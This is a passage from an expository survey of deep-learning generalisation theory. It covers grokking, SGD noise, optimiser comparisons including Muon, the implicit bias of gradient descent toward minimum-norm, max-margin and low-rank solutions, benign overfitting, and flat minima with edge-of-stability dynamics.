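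*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues instead that barriers do trap the network, until the noise of random batches eventually pushes it over them. The logarithm of the escape time is proportional to batch size divided by learning rate, so doubling the batch size would roughly square the delay. Batch noise cannot be what ends the delay in the task that Chan and colleagues studied, because they used the full training set at every step, which produces no such noise. The two accounts are based on different networks, and each may be correct for its own.

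### How much the noise in SGD contributes

In the 2010s, many researchers thought the randomness of small batches steered networks away from poor minima. In experiments with 10,000 MNIST images, Wu and colleagues found only a small effect. Their three networks reached 96.9% to 97.9% test accuracy with full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example at each step, and 97.9% to 98.5% with SGD, which uses small batches.

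Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, found a much larger gap on CIFAR-10 and then closed it. All runs in the table used ResNet-18, data augmentation and weight decay.

| Method | Steps | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training, new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
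| Also with a limit on gradient length | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Also with a gradient penalty and doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Most of the original 20-point gap did not come from a choice between minima. With the same number of passes over the data, full-batch training took 300 steps while SGD took 117,000, and it fitted the training set poorly. After the researchers trained for longer and capped the gradient's length, the training loss was similar to SGD's and the gap was about two points. The remaining gap is a better measure of what SGD's noise contributes.

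Geiping and colleagues closed the rest of the gap by adding a gradient penalty to the full-batch loss. SGD with learning rate η approximately lowers the training loss plus η/4 times the average squared length of the gradient on each batch. The penalty is the second term. Adding it to SGD, which already has this effect built in, changed the result little (95.81%).

Geiping and colleagues also removed the last source of randomness by replacing random augmentation with ten fixed variants of each image. Full-batch training then reached 95.11% accuracy and SGD 95.20%. With no augmentation at all, full-batch training reached 89.17%, while SGD reached 84.32% with default settings and 90.07% after further tuning. Retuning therefore raised SGD's accuracy by 5.75 points, about six times the 0.90-point gap between tuned SGD and full-batch training. These results showed that batch noise can be replaced,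 but by a carefully built training recipe rather than by plain gradient descent.

### SGD, Adam and Muon

More recent work compares optimisers that transform the gradient before each step. Unlike Adam, Muon (Jordan and colleagues, 2024) transforms the update to each weight matrix as a whole, keeping its directions but giving them all roughly equal strength. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the choice of optimiser affects the kind of solution a network reaches as well as the speed of training, and that researchers should design optimisers with the desired solution in mind. Optimisers have to be compared at equal training loss, because otherwise a better test result may mean only that one of them trained faster.

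On image classifiers, the differences between optimisers are small. *When and Why Muon Wins* (2026) compares Muon with SGD plus momentum by training ResNet-20, a 20-layer network, on CIFAR-10. Muon led until the learning rate dropped at epoch 80. SGD then caught up, and both finished with almost identical training loss and about 91.5% test accuracy.

In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026), with a learning-rate schedule, a version of Muon reached 94% validation accuracy, while SGD and Adam reached 92%. With a fixed learning rate, SGD fell to 80%. The generalisation gap averaged between 0.04 and 0.08 for every optimiser, with or without the schedule, so most of SGD's 12-point drop must have come from a poorer fit to the training data.

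Larger differences appear when the data contain noise that a network can memorise. *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi, 2026) analyses gradient descent and an idealised full-batch Muon on a linear classifier with matrix inputs. Each input combines a signal that indicates its class with its own random pattern, and some training labels are wrong. The classifier can use the random patterns to fit the wrong labels, but they do not help it classify new data.

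In one simulation, Braun and colleagues used 100 examples, each with a 45% chance of having a wrong label, and both Muon and gradient descent fitted all the labels after a single step. When the random patterns shared a common direction, Muon classified new inputs almost perfectly, while gradient descent did little better than chance. When the patterns pointed in many directions, gradient descent generalised substantially better. Braun and colleagues also proved that the idealised Muon can generalise well after its first step and then get much worse as training continues, even though it fits the training labels throughout. This is the reverse of grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted the training data.

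Optimisers can also differ on inputs unlike the training data, which test loss does not measure. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports on transformers trained on a task whose "skip" setting took the values 1, 2, 3, −2 and −3. Transformers trained with SGD also handled the unseen skip −1, but those trained with Muon did not. The paper attributes this to gradient descent's tendency to learn simple components of a solution before complex ones, which Muon and Adam lack.

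### Models that never reach a global minimum

Training of large language models usually stops far short of a global minimum, so the question does not apply to them directly. Developers typically train these models in a single pass over a very large body of text. When each example is new to the model, the loss on it just before the update is an estimate of the test loss, so the generalisation gap is close to zero whichever optimiser they use.

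In *When and Why Muon Wins*, a language model with 1.34 billion weights, trained on 1.0 billion tokens, ended with a validation loss of 3.22 under Muon and 6.22 under SGD with momentum. These losses correspond to giving the correct next token a typical probability of about 1 in 25 and 1 in 503. The model had more weights than training tokens but was still far from fitting them. On the smaller models in the comparison, Muon also reached a much lower training loss, so its advantage came from reducing the same loss further within the allotted training.

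The noise from small batches also stops helping when a model sees each training example only once. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, trained image and language models with one pass over the data and with many. With many passes, small batches often gave a lower test loss than large ones. With a single pass, large batches did better at every step count. When the researchers switched a single-pass run from small to large batches partway through, its loss dropped quickly and then matched that of a run that had used large batches from the start. They infer that noisy runs follow roughly the same path as noiseless ones but perform somewhat worse along it. Weight decay could still help in a single pass, so the training recipe can matter even when there is almost no generalisation gap to reduce.

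A remaining question is whether optimisers lead to models that differ in more than their average loss. In *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 124 million to 4.5 billion weights with six optimisers, including Adam and Muon, and compared their losses on many separate pieces of held-out text. All runs of a given size used the same initial weights and stream of text. On the smallest model, after 2,000 steps, the losses under the other five optimisers followed Adam's with an agreement score above 0.95, where 1 means that they differ only by a constant. Text that was hard for one model was about equally hard for the others, even though their weights had little in common. Moderate changes to the architecture also made little difference, but training on text from a different source could change which passages were hard.

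## Solutions that gradient descent is proved to prefer

The argument that gradient descent finds good solutions has two premises. The first is that, among the interpolating solutions, gradient descent reaches one with a particular property, such as a small weight norm. Theorists can prove this from the model, the loss, the training data and the starting weights. The second is that solutions with this property have low test loss. Whether this is true also depends on what produced the labels, so it can hold for one task and fail for another with the same network and training method.

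### The shortest solution in linear regression

Linear regression is the simplest case. Let the rows of a matrix X be the n training inputs, let y be the vector of labels, and let the model predict w·x with more weights than examples. The gradient of the squared-error loss, (2/n)Xᵀ(Xw − y), is always a weighted sum of the training inputs. Gradient descent from zero therefore keeps w equal to such a sum, w = Xᵀa, where a is a vector of n numbers. The same holds for SGD, because the gradient on any batch is also a weighted sum of training inputs (Bach, 2020, *Learning theory from first principles*).

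A solution of this form fits the data only if XXᵀa = y. If no training input is a linear combination of the others, exactly one a satisfies this equation, so gradient descent from zero can reach only one of the infinitely many interpolating solutions.

The solution w = Xᵀa is also the shortest one that fits the training data exactly. Any other such solution gives the same outputs on the training inputs, so it can be written as w + v, where v is nonzero and Xv = 0. Then w·v = a·(Xv) = 0, so v is at right angles to w, and |w + v|² = |w|² + |v|², which is greater than |w|². In the two-weight example, a = 0.4, so w = 0.4 × (2, 1) = (0.8, 0.4).

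Bach's derivation also gives the speed at which gradient descent learns each component of the solution along the singular directions of X. If s_i measures how much the training inputs vary along direction i, then after t steps of size γ, gradient descent has learned a fraction 1 − (1 − 2γs_i²/n)^t of component i. It learns the directions with the most variation first and may need a very long time for the others.

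### The largest margin in classification

Under the logistic loss (cross-entropy with two categories), the weights w of a linear classifier that separates its training data grow without limit. Their direction w/|w| can still converge, and it determines every predicted category. With labels y_i of +1 or −1, the margin is the smallest value of y_i w·x_i / |w|, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training point.

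Soudry and colleagues proved that, with a small enough step size, gradient descent converges in direction to the classifier with the largest margin. Their formula for the weights after t steps is

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector with y_i ŵ·x_i ≥ 1 for every example. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The starting weights do not affect the limit, because log t eventually outgrows them, whereas in regression the starting point permanently affects the result.

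This happens because, under this loss, each example pushes the weights towards classifying it correctly with a strength of about e^(−m), where m = y_i w·x_i. Suppose one training point lies at distance 1 from the boundary and another at 1.5. When the weight vector has length 2, the nearer point pushes e ≈ 2.7 times as hard, and at length 20 it pushes about 22,000 times as hard. Eventually only the nearest points have any influence, and the weights become a positive combination of them, which is the condition that identifies the largest-margin classifier.

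Gradient descent approaches the largest-margin direction very slowly. Over t steps, the training loss falls like 1/t, but the distance to that direction falls only like 1/log t. Halving the distance means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Soudry and colleagues use this to explain why training can keep improving a classifier long after the classifier fits every training example. The validation loss may rise during this time, because the loss on any misclassified example grows with the weights.

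The 1/log t rate describes only the end of training. Bao (2026) studied the beginning in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*. Let γ be the largest margin of a dataset whose inputs have length at most one. Bao proves that the cosine of the angle between the weights and the largest-margin direction rises at least as fast as a multiple of log log t until it reaches about γ, or about √γ on favourable datasets. A lower bound of the same form shows that this rate cannot be improved for small steps.

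This guarantee is weak because the weights may still be far from aligned. For γ = 0.1, the two thresholds correspond to angles of about 84 and 72 degrees. In Bao's simulations, the alignment quickly rose well above the dataset's margin, and Bao leaves the explanation as an open problem.

Other optimisers maximise different margins. Soudry and colleagues note that coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, maximises the margin divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values instead of by their Euclidean length. The idealised version of Muon maximises the margin divided by the largest singular value of the weight matrix. But several directions can achieve this maximum, so reaching it does not determine the test error. Braun and colleagues worked out which direction idealised Muon reaches in their model of class signals and random patterns. When the patterns were exactly perpendicular,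 the limiting direction contained none of the signal and the classifier did no better than chance. When they were random and only nearly perpendicular, the test error fell exponentially with the number of examples.

### How the starting scale changes the preference

Gradient descent can reach different solutions in two models that can compute the same functions. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied a diagonal linear network, f(x) = Σ_i (u_i² − v_i²) x_i. It can compute any linear function, with coefficients β_i = u_i² − v_i². All weights start at the same value α, so every coefficient starts at zero.

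Gradient flow keeps the product of u_i and v_i at α², because whenever it multiplies u_i by some factor, it divides v_i by the same factor. As a result, β_i changes at a speed proportional to √(β_i² + 4α⁴) times the slope of the loss in β_i. If α is large, the square root is nearly the same for every coefficient, and the network learns like ordinary linear regression. If α is tiny, the speed is proportional to the coefficient's current size, so coefficients that become larger early in training grow quickly while the rest stay near zero.

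Woodworth and colleagues proved exactly which solution results. If gradient flow reaches a perfect fit, that fit has the smallest value of

Q_α(β) = α² Σ_i q(β_i/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

For small z, q(z) is about z²/4, so a large α gives the solution with the smallest L2 norm. For large z, q(z) grows like |z| log|z|, and as α goes to zero the solution approaches the one with the smallest L1 norm. That solution typically has many zero coefficients. In the two-weight example, lowering α moves the solution from (0.8, 0.4) towards (1, 0).

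The L1 limit can be hard to reach. Woodworth and colleagues prove that, with 100 coefficients and a smallest L1 norm of 1, an α below e^(−1000) is enough to come within 10% of that norm. They also show that some problems do require an extremely small α. In networks with three or more layers, α need only be polynomially small, which may be one benefit of depth. Their experiments with deep ReLU networks suggest that standard starting weights are right at the edge of the large-α regime, where networks behave like kernel methods (linear models with fixed features).

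The solution that gradient descent prefers also depends on the balance between layers. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) studies diagonal networks in which each coefficient is a product of two weights that may start at different sizes. Starting one weight 19 times as large as the other has the same effect on the preference as keeping them equal and multiplying the starting scale of their product by about 9.5. Low test error for a sparse target therefore requires weights that start both small and balanced.

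In classification, by contrast, *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) finds that diagonal networks trained for long enough reach the kind of solution favoured by a small starting scale α, whatever scale they start from. Because the weights grow very slowly under the classification loss, this could take far longer than anyone would train.

In linear regression, gradient descent ends at the perfect fit closest to its starting weights. Woodworth and colleagues show that this is false for diagonal networks. There, the closest perfect fit matches gradient descent's solution in the limits of very large and very small α, but differs from it in between.

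*Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, 2026) studies a two-layer network that squares the output of each neuron and learns from a teacher network of the same kind, seeing each example once. With a small learning rate, training does end at the zero-loss solution nearest to its starting point. But the loss here is the test loss, so every zero-loss solution generalises perfectly, whichever one training selects.

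### Low rank in matrix factorisation

Matrix completion means filling in the missing entries of a matrix (the test set) from the known ones (the training set). A linear network with one hidden layer can represent the matrix as a product of two factors, W = W₂W₁, and gradient descent adjusts both factors until the product matches the known entries. If the factors are full-sized, the product can be any matrix, so the network can fit the known entries whatever values it gives the missing ones.

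In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) found that gradient descent can recover a matrix from fewer measurements than it has free entries. In one experiment, the target was a 50 × 50 symmetric matrix of rank two, meaning that all its rows are combinations of just two rows. It had 1,275 free entries, and the researchers used 300 random measurements. Gradient descent on the factors of the model's matrix W, starting near zero, recovered the target well, while gradient descent on the entries of W fitted the same measurements but recovered the target poorly.

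"Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization" (Gunasekar et al., 2017) conjectured that, as the step size and starting weights shrink to zero, gradient descent reaches the fit with the smallest nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches space along certain perpendicular directions. The paper proved the conjecture for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that the order of multiplying them does not matter. If the measurement matrices are diagonal, the result reduces to the L1 preference of diagonal networks. The proof does not work for matrices that do not commute, which include the measurements in matrix completion.

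Later work showed that the conjecture is false in general. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) used factorisations of two or more layers to complete 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and 10. When many entries were known, gradient descent and nuclear-norm minimisation both recovered the true matrix. When few were known, gradient descent found matrices with a larger nuclear norm but a lower effective rank (a smooth version of rank) than nuclear-norm minimisation did, and it predicted the missing entries better. Adding a third layer strengthened the effect.

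Arora and colleagues traced this to how singular values grow. In a factorisation with N layers, a singular value σ changes at a speed proportional to σ^(2 − 2/N) for a given loss gradient. With one layer, the speed does not depend on the singular value's size. With two layers, a singular value of 0.01 changes 100 times more slowly than one of 1, and with three layers about 460 times more slowly. Large singular values therefore grow faster, and training often fits the data before the small ones have grown.

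*Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) describes the resulting path. If every entry of the target matrix is known and the model starts at α times the identity matrix, with α tiny, each of the model's singular values stays near zero until about time log(1/α)/(2μ), where μ is its final value, and then rises quickly. With α = 10⁻⁶ and a target whose singular values are 4 and 1, the first appears at about time 1.7 and the second at about 6.9. Between those times, the model is close to the best rank-one approximation of the target.

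For partly known matrices, gradient flow from an infinitesimal start provably follows the same path as a greedy algorithm, under some technical assumptions. The algorithm first looks for a rank-one fit, then raises the allowed rank by one at a time until it finds a fit. This result led to an explicit counterexample to the nuclear-norm conjecture.

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, use a 2 × 2 matrix to rule out other norms as descriptions of the preference. The matrix has off-diagonal entries of 1, a lower-right entry of 0 and a missing upper-left entry x. Every completion has determinant x·0 − 1·1 = −1 and therefore rank two. The nuclear norm is smallest at x = 0, where both singular values equal 1. As |x| grows, one singular value grows like |x| and the other shrinks like 1/|x|, so the matrix approaches rank one while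 every norm goes to infinity.

If the layers start balanced, gradient flow on the factors cannot change the sign of the determinant, which is positive for half of random starts. When it is positive, the upper-left entry x times the lower-right entry must stay greater than the product of the off-diagonal entries. Fitting the data pushes that product to 1 and the lower-right entry to 0, so the absolute value of x must grow without limit. By the time half the sum of squared errors has fallen to 0.0001, the absolute value of x is about 70 or more.

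The missing entry is the whole test set here, and the preference for low rank drives its error to infinity, whatever finite value the true entry has. The completion with the smallest nuclear norm has x = 0 and a finite error. If the lower-right entry is a small non-zero number instead of 0, x stays finite but can still become very large.

### Margins and norms in deep networks

For nonlinear networks, the strongest general results concern classification. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by any positive c multiplies its output by c^L for some fixed L. ReLU networks with L layers and no biases have this property. The normalised margin of a homogeneous network is the smallest value of y_i f_w(x_i)/|w|^L over the training set.

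Lyu and Li (2019) proved in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* that once the training loss is low enough, a smoothed version of this margin never decreases under gradient flow. They also proved that any direction the weights approach satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which are the first-order conditions for a maximum of the margin. Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved in *Directional Convergence and Alignment in Deep Learning* that the weights settle on a single direction for a broad class of networks that includes ReLU networks.

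Despite the title of Lyu and Li's paper, satisfying the first-order conditions for the largest margin does not mean that gradient descent has found it. In a linear classifier, only the largest-margin solution satisfies these conditions, but in a deep network many other points do too.

A network with two ReLU neurons is enough to show the gap. Let f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x), and let the training set contain the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), both labelled +1. Suppose w₁ starts at (1, −1), w₂ starts at (−1, 1), and both output weights are positive. The first neuron outputs zero on (0, 1), so only (1, 0) affects its weights. Gradient descent increases its first weight and leaves the second at −1, so the neuron never responds to (0, 1). The second neuron behaves the same way with the inputs swapped.

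As training continues, the directions of the two neurons approach (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the normalised margin approaches 0.25. A single neuron pointing along (1, 1) would have a margin of 0.35. Turning each neuron slightly towards the other input would also raise the margin, so the limit is not even a local maximum. Every start with the same pattern of signs leads to this limit, so a fixed share of random starts end there. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) proves that such failures occur in many architectures, but also identifies some in which gradient flow does reach a local or global maximum.

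For regression with squared loss, Vardi and Shamir (2020) prove a more sweeping negative result in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*. Even for a single ReLU neuron, there is no fixed function of the weights that gradient flow always minimises among the perfect fits. An approximate description is possible for one neuron, but they prove a similar impossibility for networks with one hidden layer. The theorem does not rule out descriptions that follow the path of training, as Li and colleagues' greedy algorithm does.

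If no formula for the preference is available, one can try to measure it. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) assume that the trained weights minimise the training loss plus an unknown penalty, so the gradients of the loss and the penalty cancel at those weights. They choose a family of penalties, such as λ times the squared length of the weights, and find the λ that comes closest to cancelling the observed gradient. The method recovered known penalties, including the one that theory predicts for stopping training early. They also used it to estimate the effect of dropout, which switches off random units during training.

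However, the method cannot identify which perfect fit gradient descent selects. Under squared loss the gradient is zero at every interpolating solution, so the penalty has no gradient to cancel. A second version measures differences between the actual steps and the loss gradient, but plain full-batch gradient descent follows that gradient exactly. The method is better suited to studying what dropout, small batches and early stopping add to gradient descent.

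### When the shortest solution predicts well

The smallest-norm solution of a linear regression fits the noise in the labels along with the signal. For Gaussian inputs that vary equally in all d directions, Bach gives an exact version of Hastie and colleagues' formula for the excess loss, where σ² is again the noise variance and r² the squared length of the true weights:

σ²n/(d − n − 1) + r²(d − n)/d.

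As d increases with n fixed, the first term, which comes from noise, goes to zero, so fitting the noise does no harm. But the second term goes to r², the excess loss of a model that always predicts zero, so the solution learns nothing that helps it predict new data.

Both terms can be small if the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when this happens in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. For the directions after the k-th, define two measures of how many there effectively are:

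r_k = (Σ_{i>k} λ_i)/λ_{k+1} and R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λ_i)²/(Σ_{i>k} λ_i²).

Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. Noise then adds an excess loss of order σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*}), with a matching lower bound. Overfitting is therefore harmless only if there are far fewer high-variance directions than examples, and far more low-variance directions than examples. The total variance must also be small compared with nλ₁ for the signal to survive.

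Suppose ten directions have variance 1 and a million have variance 0.0001. The target uses only the first ten, with r² = 1, and there are 1,000 training examples with label noise of variance 1. The smallest-norm solution fits every noisy label exactly, yet its excess loss is only about 0.02. Any two inputs are almost perpendicular within the million low-variance directions, so the model can store each example's noise there with little effect on its predictions for new inputs. These directions also act like a penalty on the other ten weights, making them about 9% too small.

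Overfitting is harmless only under demanding conditions. Bartlett and colleagues show that when the data have infinitely many dimensions, and the variance of the i-th falls like i^(−α) times a power of log i, α must be exactly 1 and the logarithmic factor must make the total variance finite. Harmless overfitting is easier to get when the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples, as in the example above. If the target depended on the low-variance directions, the solution would capture almost none of it.

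### When another solution predicts better

The solution with the smallest L2 norm can generalise poorly when the target is sparse. Woodworth and colleagues consider inputs that vary equally in d directions and a target that depends on only r* of them. The solution with the smallest L1 norm needs a number of examples proportional to r* log d, whereas the one with the smallest L2 norm needs a number proportional to d. With d = 1,000, 100 examples, noise variance 0.01 and a target of squared norm 1, Bach's formula gives the smallest-L2-norm solution an excess loss of 0.90, barely better than the 1.00 from always predicting zero.

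A diagonal network with a small starting scale does well on the same data because it approaches the solution with the smallest L1 norm. Woodworth and colleagues found that the starting scale must be extremely small when there are only just enough examples for the L1 solution to generalise, but can be much larger with slightly more data. Both models represent exactly the linear functions and both are trained by gradient descent, so the difference comes from how the weights enter the formula and how large they are at the start.

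When labels are noisy, it can also be better not to fit them exactly. Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared length of the weights and generally leaves some training error. The excess losses below assume d = 1,000, r² = 1, noise variance 0.25 and equal variation in all directions. The ridge values use the best penalty and a standard approximation for large random matrices.

| Training examples | Smallest-norm solution | Ridge regression |
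|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 900 | 2.37 | 0.43 |

The penalty hardly matters with 200 examples. With 900 examples, nearly as many as there are weights, the smallest-norm solution needs very large weights to fit the noise and does worse than always predicting zero.

Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect to ridge regression, because it has not yet learned the directions in which the inputs vary least. In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) prove that, with a suitable stopping time, gradient descent's excess loss is always at most a constant factor times that of ridge regression. On some problems, ridge regression's excess loss is larger by a factor that grows as a power of the number of examples, even with the best penalty. They also use ideas from benign overfitting to construct problems on which single-pass SGD does much better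 than gradient descent.

The same holds more strongly in classification. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025), Wu, Bartlett, Telgarsky and colleagues study labels drawn at random from a logistic model, so that even the true weights misclassify some examples. With early stopping, the logistic test loss of gradient descent approaches the best possible value as the number of training examples grows. If training continues towards the largest-margin direction, the test loss goes to infinity, because the classifier gives wrong labels probabilities that approach 1.

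Fitting all the training labels can also reduce accuracy. For some of these problems, early-stopped gradient descent comes close to the best possible error rate with a polynomial number of examples, while any classifier that fits all the labels needs exponentially many.

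## Flat minima

The size of gradient descent's steps can also affect which minimum it reaches. Large steps overshoot in a narrow valley of the loss surface, so gradient descent with large steps can settle only where the loss rises slowly in every direction. Researchers since Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in the 1990s have suspected that these flat minima generalise better than sharp ones. If so, flatness could explain why gradient descent does well. But it would give gradient descent an advantage over other ways of finding a perfect fit only if those methods did not also end at flat minima.

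### Sharpness and volume

Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss at a minimum. Moving the weights a short distance δ along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about λδ²/2. Sharpness usually means the largest eigenvalue, which gives the fastest rise. Some papers instead use the trace of H, the sum of its eigenvalues, which is proportional to the average rise over random directions.

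The network f(x) = a·w·x, trained on the single example x = 1, y = 1, has sharpness 2(a² + w²) at each of its minima. The sharpness is 4 at (a, w) = (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), although both minima compute the same function. In the two-weight linear network, H is the same everywhere, so every minimum has sharpness 10. These minima include gradient descent's solution (0.8, 0.4), with a test loss of 0.2, and (−10, 22), with a test loss of 605. Any linear regression under squared loss also has equal sharpness at all its minima, so flatness cannot explain why the shortest solution generalises well there.

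Sharpness describes the loss surface around one minimum, while volume is the total probability of a set of solutions under the prior over weights. Many narrow basins can together have more volume than a single wide one. The literature often conflates the two ideas. For instance, *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) uses "volume hypothesis" for the claim that gradient descent is biased towards minima with large volumes. The volume hypothesis as defined here concerns random draws, so its truth doesn't depend on how gradient descent behaves.

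### The largest stable step

For a loss with a single weight, L(w) = ½sw², the sharpness is s and the gradient is sw. A gradient descent step of size η changes w to (1 − ηs)w, so after t steps the weight is (1 − ηs)^t times its starting value. The weight converges to the minimum only if 1 − ηs lies between −1 and 1, which requires s < 2/η. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. At s = 15, each step halves the distance to the minimum and crosses to the other side. At s = 25, each step multiplies the distance by 1.5, so the weight moves away however close it started.

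Near a minimum of a deep network, the loss is approximately quadratic, so gradient descent moves along each eigenvector of the Hessian H as if it were training a single weight. Whether it can stay near the minimum therefore depends on the largest eigenvalue of H, called the sharpness. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (2024), call a minimum stable if iterates that start close to it remain close, and show that in the quadratic approximation this happens exactly when the sharpness is at most 2/η, where η is the step size.

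The network f(x) = a·w·x illustrates the effect of the limit. From the starting point (4, 0), gradient descent with tiny steps ends near (4.01, 0.25), where the sharpness is about 32. With η = 0.1, that minimum is unstable. The loss climbs from 1 to about 30 in three steps, and the weights then settle near (−0.91, −1.09), where the sharpness is about 4.1. The larger step size leads to a much flatter minimum, but the network computes the same function at both minima.

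### The edge of stability

In practice, gradient descent often reaches this limit. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained a fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with full-batch gradient descent. Sharpness rose until it reached 2/η, where η is the step size, and then oscillated around that value, according to Wu, Wang and Fazel (2025) in *Theoretical Insights on Training Instability in Deep Learning*. The rise is called progressive sharpening, and the later regime is called the edge of stability. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) gives the example of a three-layer network with a step size of 0.5, for which the limit is 4, and notes that the 2/η threshold appears across architectures, datasets and losses.

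The limit differs for other training methods. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), preconditioning changes the matrix whose largest eigenvalue is limited, and batch size changes how momentum affects the limit. Wu, Wang and Fazel report that if SGD converges while training on labels with random noise added, the trace of H also has a limit proportional to 1/η.

Progressive sharpening weakens the first half of the flat-minima argument, that gradient descent favours flat minima. The step size mainly limits how sharp a region training can stay in, and a smaller step size raises that limit. Training drifts into sharper regions until it reaches the limit, so gradient descent often works in about the sharpest region its step size allows. Something must also push it back when it crosses the limit. Wang and Roberts (2026) attribute this to the rotation of the directions of greatest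 curvature when training becomes unstable, which guides the weights towards flatter regions, according to the University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions*.

### One function, any sharpness

The second half of the argument is that flat minima have a small generalisation gap. One intuition is that the test loss surface resembles the training loss surface, slightly shifted. A small shift barely raises the loss at the bottom of a wide valley, but it can raise it a lot at the bottom of a narrow one.

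Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised the best-known objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Multiplying a ReLU network's hidden weights by α and dividing its output weights by α keeps its function the same but multiplies the output-weight block of H by α². From any minimum where H is not zero, such rescaling can therefore reach an arbitrarily sharp one without changing any prediction. The step from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) in f(x) = a·w·x is a rescaling of this kind.

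Measuring the size of the basin instead does not help. Dinh and colleagues prove that, in these networks, the connected region of loss below a given cutoff around any minimum has infinite volume, because it extends without limit along the rescaling direction. Huang and colleagues' estimates were finite because they followed straight lines, which soon leave this curved region. Probability under a prior avoids this problem because it cannot exceed one.

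The objection shows that some sharp minima generalise well, but leaves open whether any flat minimum generalises badly. Gradient descent may also never reach the lopsided weights that the construction needs. Measuring sharpness by moving each weight in proportion to its size removes the effect of rescaling. Even so, sharpness is hard to compare between architectures. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) finds that a lower bound on the sharpness of the flattest perfect fit grows in proportion to depth. For example, if a network multiplies its input by L weights in turn and must map 1 to 1, its flattest minima have sharpness 2L.

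### Stable minima with one-dimensional inputs

For one-dimensional inputs, flatness provably limits the gap. Qiao and colleagues study a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, of any width, whose inputs x lie between −x_max and x_max. The graph of such a network f consists of straight segments joined at kinks. With half the mean squared error as the training loss L, they prove that

∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ λ/2 − ½ + x_max √(2L),

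where λ is the sharpness. The integral adds up the changes in slope at the kinks, each multiplied by a weight g(x) that depends only on the training inputs. For typical data, g is large in the middle and falls to almost nothing near the outermost points.

At a stable minimum, λ/2 is at most 1/η. If the network also fits its data exactly, the total weighted change in slope is at most 2 for a step size of 0.4 and at most 99.5 for a step size of 0.01, so larger steps restrict stable minima to smoother functions. Qiao and colleagues deduce that the generalisation gap at any stable minimum shrinks with the number of examples n at least as fast as n^(−2/5), up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee applies only away from the edges of the data, where g does not vanish.

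With noisy labels, these stable minima are not global minima. Suppose that n inputs are equally spaced and the labels are pure noise of size σ. Neighbouring inputs are about 1/n apart and their labels differ by about σ, so a curve through all the points has slopes of order σn. Its slope changes by about that much at each of the n points, so the total change is of order σn². The inequality then implies that every interpolating solution has sharpness at least of order n². Gradient descent can settle at one only if its step size is of order 1/n² or smaller, however many neurons the network has. At an ordinary step size, it therefore generalises well because it does not converge to any global minimum.

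An experiment with 100 neurons and 30 noisy points from a tent-shaped function fits this account. With a step size of 0.4, gradient descent learned a curve with few kinks that missed many of the labels, while with 0.01 it learned a much more jagged curve. The error against the true function was lowest at an intermediate step size, since very large steps flatten the tent as well as the noise. In theory, if a stable solution has lower training error than the true function, its error against the true function shrinks at close to the best possible rate, n^(−4/5), again away from the edges. Kernel ridge regression cannot beat n^(−3/4) in the worst case, according to Wu, Wang and Fazel. Qiao and colleagues have not proved that gradient descent reaches such a low training error, but it did in their experiments.

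### Why more dimensions weaken the guarantee

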